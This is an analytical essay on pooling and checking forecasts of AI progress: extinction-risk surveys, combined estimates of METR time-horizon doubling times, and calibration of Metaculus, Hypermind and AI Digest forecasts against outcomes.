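In the tournament, the median expert gave a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. If they had disagreed mainly because they had different information, sharing it should have brought them closer. Some participants blamed slow written exchanges for the lack of persuasion, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it gives little support to extremizing the average of their probabilities.

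The published 95% intervals for total extinction risk looked surprisingly narrow, with upper limits two to five times the lower ones. These intervals described uncertainty about each group's median, not the range of its members' views or any member's own uncertainty.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows the same contrast. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the mean runs only from about 15.0% to 17.4%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the survey, depending on the question, gave at least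 a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

These remain the standard figures for researchers, although they are three years old. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* But Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

Other samples give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the question. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so they do not represent the public. Individual statements are harder still to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no stated time limit, from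 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are for different events, so their average would not be a forecast of either.

AI models agree with each other far more than people do. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. If an analyst treated every model and every researcher as an independent source, the standard error of the mean would be 0.3 points for the models and 0.6 for the researchers, and inverse-variance weighting would give the models 82% of the weight. But Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect choices made in training and their training data, including published surveys of experts, in which case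 their agreement is mostly repetition.

No pooling rule can preserve a disagreement about the probability of a single event, because the result is always one probability. A linear pool of dates, by contrast, can have two peaks. Suppose everyone on one panel puts a risk at 16%, while on another panel 80% of members say 2% and 20% say 72%. Both panels average 16%, but on the second at least one camp is badly wrong, and evidence about which one could move the estimate to near 2% or 72%. Research into the disagreement is therefore much more valuable in the second case, and there is a stronger argument for a policy that is easy to strengthen or reverse. Readers can see this only if the analyst publishes the spread of answers with the average.

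## A worked combination of published doubling times

Several groups have estimated how fast time horizons double. This section applies the methods described so far to those estimates. The combined figures are only illustrative, and none of the groups has published or endorsed them.

### The estimates

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an exploratory check, growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the longer trend to within 11%. But by January 2026, METR's published doubling times for the period since 2023 were shorter than its long-run figure of 196 days, on both its old and its new tasks.

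The 2026 reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a different model to the results from the new tasks and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. The author could not afford to time humans on them and instead asked four AI models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores. With those estimates, the doubling time was 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). The author also guessed the human times for three of the tasks, and the models' estimates were three to eight times as long. Calibrating the estimates to these guesses gave a doubling time of 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8).

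Two groups have applied METR's approach to cybersecurity. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

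| Estimate | Date | Tasks | Period | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, old tasks, long run | 2025 | 170, mostly software | 2019–2025 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| METR, old tasks, recent | 2025 | the same 170 | since 2023 | 5.4 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| METR, version 1.1 | January 2026 | 228, mostly software | since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| Reanalysis of version 1.1 | 2026 | the same 228 | since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.7 to 5.1 |
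| WeirdML, calibrated | 2026 | 17, machine learning | June 2023 to February 2026 | 5.7 | 4.4 to 6.8 |
| METR, version 1.1, latest period | January 2026 | 228, mostly software | since 2024 | 2.9 | – |
| METR's replication on SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | software repositories | to early 2025 | under 3 | – |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | February 2026 | cybersecurity | since late 2024 | 4.7 | – |
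| Lyptus Research | 2026 | offensive cybersecurity | since 2024 | 5.7 | – |

The last four rows are headline figures without an interval from which to calculate an error, so they cannot be included in a weighted average. Their weights would depend on the error, so assuming one would make the weights arbitrary too.

### Which estimates are separate sources

A reasonable target is the doubling time, since 2023, of leading AI systems' 50% horizon on software and machine learning tasks. METR's long-run figure covers a different period, so it estimates the same quantity only if the growth rate has stayed constant. The cybersecurity figures are for a different kind of work, and the UK institute's figure also uses a different success rate.

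The same data can produce very different doubling times depending on what is measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to find the length of the longest tasks on which an AI system is still more reliable than the humans METR timed. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The 1.9-month figure does not belong in this combination because it measures the growth of a different quantity.

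The first four rows of the table rely on METR's tests. The two older estimates use the same tasks and many of the same systems, most of those tasks are also in version 1.1, and the reanalysis adds no new test results. WeirdML is the only other measurement programme with an interval. It has its own tasks and human times, but it is not fully independent because it copies METR's method and tests some of the same systems. If several developers happened to release strong systems early, both trends would look steeper.

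### From intervals to a combined estimate

The calibrated WeirdML interval runs from 4.4 to 6.8 months. On the logarithmic scale its width is ln(6.8/4.4), or 0.435, and a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. The stated standard error is therefore 0.435/3.92, or 0.111. This is approximate because the interval extends further below the estimate of 5.7 months than above it, even on the logarithmic scale.

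The same conversion gives 0.082 for METR's long-run estimate, 0.126 for its recent estimate on the old tasks, 0.104 for version 1.1 and 0.082 for the reanalysis. The next table combines all five estimates, then only the four that start in 2023, and then only METR's version 1.1 and WeirdML, one from each programme.

| Result (months) | All five estimates | Four since 2023 | One per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
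| Weighted average | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary 95% interval | 4.7 to 5.6 | 4.3 to 5.2 | 4.2 to 5.7 |
| Interval scaled by the Birge ratio | 4.4 to 6.1 | 4.1 to 5.5 | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| Random-effects interval for the mean | 4.0 to 6.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 | 0.8 to 30 |
| Prediction interval for a new setting | 3.0 to 8.8 | 3.2 to 7.3 | 0.3 to 80 |

The random-effects intervals use the Hartung–Knapp correction, with a safeguard that prevents the correction from narrowing them. The prediction intervals use k − 1 degrees of freedom.

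An analyst who combined all five estimates in the usual way would report a doubling time of 5.2 months, give or take two weeks. Only one of the five lies inside that interval. Estimates based on METR's data receive 85% of the weight, including 28% for the reanalysis and 17% for METR's own estimate from the same tasks. The reanalysis gets more weight because its stated error is smaller, but its author warns that treating human working times as exact makes its intervals too narrow.

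Dropping the long-run estimate reduces Q from 16.3 to 6.2. Much of the disagreement was therefore between estimates for different periods. The Birge ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.4, but the lower ratio partly reflects duplicated evidence, because two of the four remaining estimates describe the same test results and so agree at 4.3 months.

Keeping one estimate per programme removes that repetition but leaves only two sources. The single difference between them is the only basis for estimating the heterogeneity, so the random-effects interval runs from 0.8 to 30 months. Neither end is plausible given the trend charts. The scaled interval looks more sensible, but with only two sources it is unreliable too.

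Outside information about the spread can help. METR's estimate moved by 0.23 on the logarithmic scale when it changed its tasks, and the METR and WeirdML estimates differ by 0.28. If τ is set at 0.2, the interval for the mean is 3.6 to 6.8 months and the prediction interval for another set of similar tasks is 3.0 to 8.2 months. These ranges seem the most defensible of those calculated here, though they depend on a τ chosen by judgement.

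### How much the choices matter

The disagreement between the two programmes depends on a calibration based on one person's guesses about three tasks. Without it, WeirdML's doubling time is 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3. Q falls from 3.4 to 0.5, and the ordinary combination is 4.5 months with an interval of 3.9 to 5.3. There is no clear reason to prefer either version. The author is fairly sure that the AI models overestimate human times for the highest scores, which favours the calibration, but horizons calculated separately for easy and hard score thresholds agree better without it.

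METR also published its January figures before it corrected an error in its curve fitting. According to METR, the error raised the horizon estimates for strong systems and lowered those for weak ones, which made the trend slightly too steep. By a rough calculation, cutting the latest horizons by 20% would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, from 131 days to 138.

Allowing for uncertainty in human working times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. None of these variations tested whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because METR timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

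Restricting the comparison to systems released since 2024 makes the estimates less similar. METR's figure is 2.9 months, the UK institute's 4.7 and Lyptus's 5.7. An interval based only on the scatter of these three, on the logarithmic scale, is centred on 4.3 months and runs from 1.8 to 10. It would apply to a reader interested in technical tasks in general, and only if 80% and 50% horizons grow at the same rate. METR's data up to early 2025 supported that assumption, but readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the two had since grown at different rates.

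### Four curves through the same data

Every doubling time above assumes exponential growth, so none of the intervals includes the possibility that the growth rate is changing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption with a Bayesian item-response model. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model estimates ability and task difficulty together, and it lets difficulty rise on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task.

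The author then modeled ability as a function of release date in four ways. A straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve lets growth speed up, a power law lets it speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. The author fitted each version to all the test results at once and scored it on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, and the predicted probabilities were almost equally well calibrated, but the four versions implied widely different dates.

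| Growth curve | 50% horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | 50% horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
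| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of these curves would probably fit the early years badly. He expected a constant doubling time or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the author refitted the curves to all the data, their scores differed by only about three points, but the early systems produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve matched well.

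METR defends its exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. Linear growth here adds a fixed number of minutes to the horizon each year, whereas the straight line in the reanalysis represents a fixed number of doublings each year. METR therefore ruled out different curves from those in the reanalysis, using data from before most of the recent acceleration, and the two results are compatible. METR also rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is a reason to give little weight to an early ceiling, but the data provide little evidence about a later one.

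A forecast can include uncertainty about the curve's shape by using a linear pool of the curves. With equal weights on the three that keep growing, the average date for a one-month horizon is March 2028. The standard deviation is about 6 months, up from less than 4 for the exponential alone. Disagreement between the curves accounts for nearly half of the pooled variance at a one-month horizon and over 60% at 125 years. Equal weights on all four curves would put about a quarter of the probability on never reaching either horizon. The weights have to be chosen by judgement because the fit doesn't determine them.

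### Extending a trend by a year or two

A simple example shows why curves that fit equally well can diverge so quickly. Suppose that T = 36 months of data suggest a steady doubling every 4.3 months, with the horizon at 12 hours by the end. A second curve differs from this trend by

c(t² − T²/12) doublings,

where t is the number of months from the middle of the period. The term T²/12 makes the steady trend the best straight-line fit to the second curve. The gap is largest at the two ends, where it equals cT²/6. Setting c to 0.0023 makes it half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4.

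If 14 evenly spaced systems each had METR's usual error bar of a factor of two in both directions, and their errors were independent, the bend would be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. An analysis of the data could easily miss it.

| Time | Steady doubling | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| End of the data | 12 hours | 17 hours |
| One year later | 83 hours | 296 hours |
| Two years later | 575 hours (over three working months) | 8,200 hours (about four working years) |

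After two years the curves differ by a factor of 14. The ordinary interval of 4.7 to 5.6 months implies growth of 19 to 33 times over the same period, a range of only a factor of 1.7. A forecaster who extrapolated from that interval would miss most of the uncertainty.

The period used to estimate the doubling time matters just as much. When Cotra forecast the longest horizon any system would reach by the end of 2026, the longest measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated. From the same starting point, a doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 41 hours, and one of 2.9 months gives about 110. METR measured about 12 hours within weeks of the forecast, which favours the faster rates, but METR's January task set is too easy to distinguish a horizon of 41 hours from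 one of 110.

### Is the trend bending?

Recent growth has been faster than the long-run average, but it may not keep accelerating. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributes the change to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training in which systems learn from whether their own attempts succeed. It forecasts a return to roughly seven months in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets. Two years at the faster rate would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. None of the four curves in the reanalysis includes such a temporary burst between two periods of slower growth.

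Part of the apparent acceleration in horizons may come from the scale itself, because Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In METR's version 1.1, the horizon was under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so leading systems crossed most of that range while horizons seemed to accelerate. If Fithian's curve is right, steady progress in ability would have produced some of the acceleration, and the doubling time since 2024 is too short to extrapolate to longer tasks.

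Other evidence points towards real acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index to find that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The finding therefore does not depend on human working times, but it concerns one company and covers only about a year of faster progress.

For longer forecasts, the assumed acceleration can matter more than anything measured so far. In a January note, METR pointed out that changing one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, how much harder each further doubling becomes, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There was little data for estimating that setting. In the same note, METR extended the long-run trend, which reaches a one-month horizon in 2030. That is more than a year later than under the reanalysis's constant doubling time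 and over two years later than under its quadratic curve.

### A sentence for a report

The estimates would justify this sentence: "Since 2023, the length of software and machine learning tasks that leading AI systems complete about half the time has doubled roughly every four to six months on two sets of tests." It specifies the tasks, the period and the success rate, and its range covers both programmes' central estimates. It describes past results, and it does not call the range a 95% interval because two overlapping programmes do not provide enough evidence for one.

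They would not justify "AI capabilities are doubling every 5.2 months, give or take two weeks." The two-week margin comes from counting METR's results four times, and "are doubling" assumes that an average over several years still holds. "AI capabilities" also covers far more than the tests measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated 80% horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but OpenAI's horizon on real work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolated.

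## Crowd forecasts of AI progress against outcomes

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon, but online crowds have made hundreds of shorter-term forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known. Comparing the two helps show whether the combined forecasts were too narrow or too wide, and whether they tended to miss in one direction.

### Checking a forecast after the outcome

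The simplest check is to measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the number of outcomes inside their 50% intervals varies like the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

Coverage doesn't measure how far outside an interval an outcome fell, or on which side. A fuller check uses the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome. Over many questions, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the forecast ranges are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the ranges are too wide. Clustering at one end suggests bias.

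A calibrated forecast can still be too vague to be useful. The log score rewards both calibration and precision. One version is

log₂(f(x)/g(x)),

where f(x) is the density the forecast gave to the outcome x, and g(x) is the density under an even spread over the allowed range. A score of 1 means the forecast gave the outcome twice the density of the even spread, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the even spread.

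If the errors are normal and the true error is R times the stated one, the average score falls short of what the right width would have earned by

[(R² − 1)/2 − ln R]/ln 2.

The log score penalizes ranges that are too narrow more than ranges that are too wide. On average, a range half as wide as it should be loses 1.2 points, and one twice as wide as it should be loses 0.5.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Testing calibration takes many questions. If events given a 70% probability really happen 60% of the time, an analyst needs about 170 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

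### How Metaculus and Hypermind combine forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting platform with thousands of participants, publishes two combined forecasts. One of them, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. According to Metaculus, it works because individual biases generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with better past scores and then extremizes the result, pushing it towards greater confidence. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* calls the algorithm proprietary. The algorithm's weights reward past performance, as Cooke's do, but participants build up their scores on many topics instead of on test questions from one field.

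Hypermind, another forecasting platform, begins with something close to a linear pool. It divides the possible values into hundreds of bins, adds up the participants' probabilities in each bin, and rescales the totals (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021, *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables*). Participants also predict what the crowd will say, and Hypermind raises the probability of values that are more popular than participants predicted.

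The adjustment comes from a method for choosing between fixed answers. Suppose 60% of a crowd chooses A and 40% chooses B. A's supporters expect 30% of the crowd to choose B, and B's supporters expect 80% to choose A. The method multiplies B's share by 0.8/0.3 and A's share by 0.3/0.8. After the shares are rescaled to total 100%, B has 83%. The idea is that B's supporters may know something the majority does not, since they chose B while expecting to be outnumbered.

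Servan-Schreiber and Balick described this procedure for a contest about AI in 2030. Hypermind may have used a different one for the benchmark forecasts discussed below.

### Sixteen numeric questions

In July 2021, an independent analyst examined Metaculus's record on AI questions. The analyst used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, to avoid crediting forecasters for answers that had become obvious.

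Sixteen resolved questions had numerical answers with a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress. Progress was faster or less safe than predicted in eight cases and slower or safer in the other eight. Only two outcomes fell inside the forecasters' middle 50% interval, when about eight would have if the forecasts were well calibrated. Both were counts of papers published on a topic in a year, which forecasters could estimate by extending a trend.

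If the intervals were calibrated and the outcomes independent, the chance of two or fewer hits would be about 0.2%. Independence is doubtful, because one event can make several forecasts miss. If the forecasts had come in eight pairs that always hit or missed together, the chance would be 3.5%.

If the forecasts had the right centres and normal errors, the hit rate can also be used to estimate how much they understated those errors. A normal distribution has half its probability within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle and one-eighth within 0.157, so the true errors were about 4.3 times the stated ones (0.674/0.157). But two hits in 16 are compatible with a long-run hit rate between 1.6% and 38%, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 35. With a factor of 1.3, nominal 95% intervals would contain the outcome about 85% of the time. With a factor of 4.3, they would contain it only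 35% of the time.

The misses fell equally on both sides, so shifting every forecast in one direction would have helped little. Wider ranges would have helped, and by mid-2021 anyone using similar forecasts had a reason to widen them, though it was far less clear by how much. The next table applies the log score formula to three possible states of the record.

| True error ÷ stated error | Points lost if left alone | Points lost if widened 1.5 times | Points lost if widened 4.3 times |
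|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4.3 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 0 |

Widening the forecasts by half does little harm if they were fine and prevents most of the loss if they were badly overconfident. Applying the best estimate of 4.3 is riskier with only sixteen questions, although it would do better if the estimate were right.

On the yes-or-no questions, forecasters expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If their probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was 2.5%. Yet the Brier score was 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 their probabilities implied. Moving all the probabilities closer to 50% would therefore have barely improved the score, but lowering them somewhat would have helped.

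Six of the seven questions about dates that had resolved did so earlier than predicted, but this sample is biased toward early events because questions whose events come late are still open. The analyst therefore also counted the open questions, and found that only two of the five events given at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis had happened. Forecasters may have expected progress too soon, although at least one of the open questions arguably should have resolved already.

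### Biases that cancel out

A larger test came from a tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated where each outcome fell in the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when the question closed. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

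Across all questions, the outcomes' percentiles in the forecast distributions were consistent with an even spread, so there was no sign of an overall bias. But the forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of publications. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, though that could have been chance. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average. If benchmark outcomes land around the 70th percentile on average and an equal number of other outcomes land around the 30th, the overall average is the 50th, the same as for unbiased forecasts.

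The overall test could also have missed ranges that were too narrow. With 69 questions, it rejects an even spread only if the observed and expected cumulative shares differ by at least about 16 percentage points somewhere. If the true errors were 1.5 times the stated ones, the largest expected gap would be about 10 points, so the test would usually not detect the problem.

Prieto did find signs of overconfidence on one side. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For calibrated forecasts, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should fall below the 10th percentile. If the forecasts were centred correctly and the errors were normally distributed, this pattern would require the errors to have a standard deviation at least 1.9 times what the forecasts implied. A downward bias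 in the outcomes for computing power and publications could also produce this pattern.

While the tournament was running, the evidence better supported modestly widening the forecast ranges than the natural correction of raising benchmark forecasts and lowering those for computing power and publications. The 2021 analysis had not separated these categories, and an earlier Metaculus series had too few resolved questions to separate them.

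It's unclear how much of the pattern would recur. The largest errors in forecasts of computing power came from a rise in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, or preprint counts over periods so short that conference deadlines may have mattered more than growth. Overestimates of these quantities are weak evidence about whether forecasters overestimated AI.

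The average log score on the AI questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. About 70% of the AI forecasts gave the actual result more probability than an even spread would have. Even a perfect forecast doesn't always do this. For the sum of two dice, it does so only two-thirds of the time.

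Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and even 25 may be enough to average out most of the error they do not share.

### What performance weights and extremizing achieved

In 2023, a critic described Metaculus's Community Prediction on AI questions as close to random, based on a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that the score covered only a small subset of its AI questions and published results for all 152 that had resolved.

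| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 questions with a range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to ranges. It averages the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the result be x or less?" As with the Brier score, lower scores are better.

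A Brier score of 0.207 is better than it looks, because some events are hard to predict. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance should expect to score 0.24 on it. Metaculus found by simulation that a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares the community with a simple rule that predicts from how often earlier questions in the same category resolved "yes". On AI questions, the rule scored 0.248 and the community scored 0.210. The community scored 0.127 across all topics, so AI questions were either harder than most or attracted worse forecasts.

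The Metaculus Prediction did better than the median on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on ranges. The gap on ranges was wider in the log score, which was about 0.84 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.97 for the median. A Metaculus employee explained in a comment that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the worst of these questions and that extremizing increased the overconfidence. The gap in CRPS is very small because the CRPS is capped, whereas the log score has no lower limit.

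Under the log score, the average loss grows quickly as forecasters understate their error more. If the true error is twice the stated error, the average loss is 1.2 points. Narrowing the stated range by another third raises the ratio to three and the loss to 4.2 points.

These comparisons do not separate the effects of performance weights and extremizing, since the Metaculus Prediction uses both. But the 2021 analysis had already found that ranges were too narrow, while yes-or-no probabilities had about the right confidence. From then on, it would have been sensible to stop extremizing ranges and continue extremizing yes-or-no probabilities. In the earlier series from 2019 and 2020, Prieto found weak evidence that yes-or-no probabilities were too cautious. Roughly doubling their log odds fitted the 23 outcomes best, but the uncertainty was large enough that leaving them unchanged could also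 have been right.

### Hypermind's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group ran a contest on Hypermind, where forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two benchmarks that drew the most attention were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the second year's forecasts with the results.

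| Benchmark and date | Hypermind's central forecast | Outcome | Position of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Images altered to fool AI, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | Inside |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Far above the forecast range |

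Well-calibrated forecasters would miss two of four 90% intervals about 5% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. The size of the misses is stronger evidence of poor calibration. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise about 6 points in the first year, and it rose 43.

Almost all of that gain came from one system, Google's Minerva, whose developers published its results on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. A distribution with a long upper tail or a second peak describes progress that arrives in jumps better than one with its centre simply moved upwards.

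Hypermind's interface restricted the forecasts participants could give. They chose a most likely value, a standard deviation and a skew, and for some questions the platform capped the standard deviation. The cap limits how much uncertainty people can express, so a linear pool of their forecasts is too narrow unless they disagree enough to make up for it. Metaculus, by contrast, let people combine several distributions with different weights.

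In 2021, before any outcome was known, one participant complained that the cap made the crowd's forecasts much too narrow, so there was already a case for widening them. There was also a precedent for a sudden jump, because scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of its release.

The cap does not explain the whole miss on MATH. The same participant later estimated that, without the cap, the MMLU result would have had a 40% chance of falling inside their 90% interval, but the MATH result would still have had a 90% chance of being above their 95th percentile. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from a group with a strong record, which used a tool without the cap. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

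Expert advice in 2021 would not have moved the forecasts in the right direction either. Steinhardt was surprised at how much progress the crowd expected on MATH, and the participant who complained about the cap predicted slower progress than the crowd did. The crowd's median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. By then, leading systems scored above 97% on a subset of the questions.

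#### Correcting the second year's forecasts

By July 2022, a year of errors had made it reasonable to adjust the crowd's forecasts by type of question. The crowd had underestimated progress on all three benchmarks of general ability and overestimated it on the benchmark of resistance to manipulated images.

One way to calculate the shift is in log odds, which keep the corrected score below 100%. The three first-year errors were 1.94 for MATH, 0.44 for MMLU and 0.12 for video recognition. Adding the middle error, 0.44, to the 2023 forecasts raises MATH from 64.1% to 73.6% and MMLU from 72.5% to 80.4%. Both corrected forecasts are closer to the outcomes, but MMLU is still 6 points too low. Adding the average error, 0.83, would have put MMLU within a point of the outcome but MATH 11 points too high. Two questions are too few to show which version is better, and the crowd had already raised its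 forecasts after the first year.

For MMLU, the details of the benchmark provided a better correction. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, Steinhardt noted that a system called Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but that Minerva scored about 20 points higher on the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the test. Combining the two systems' strengths would give about 74%, already above Hypermind's median forecast for a year later. Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to take this into account.

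Metaculus did better that year. Its median for MATH was about 74%, with a quarter of the probability above 83%, and its median for MMLU was about 83%. Steinhardt judged these forecasts well calibrated, although that rests on only two outcomes, with MATH slightly lower than expected and MMLU slightly higher. Shifting these forecasts upwards as well would therefore have helped on MMLU but hurt on MATH. A bias found on one platform may not exist on another, even for the same benchmark in the same year.

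### The 2025 survey

The most recent detailed check covers forecasts made around the start of 2025 by 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
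| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. Even with unbiased forecasts, at least four of five results would be above the median 19% of the time.

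Adding the 2022 shift of 0.44 to the log odds of the four percentage forecasts would have reduced their average miss from 10.1 points to 8.5. It would have considerably improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, but made the one for SWE-bench Verified worse and turned a nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast into one that was 10 points too high. The average improvement is much smaller than for Hypermind's 2023 forecasts, which came from different forecasters.

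Some misses had causes that forecasters could have checked at the time. The survey's starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but by December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's growth factor of 3.4 to the December figure gives about $22 billion. That removes some of the error, but revenue also grew 4.8-fold over the year, faster than most people expected. On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

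Forecasters can also overreact to new results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

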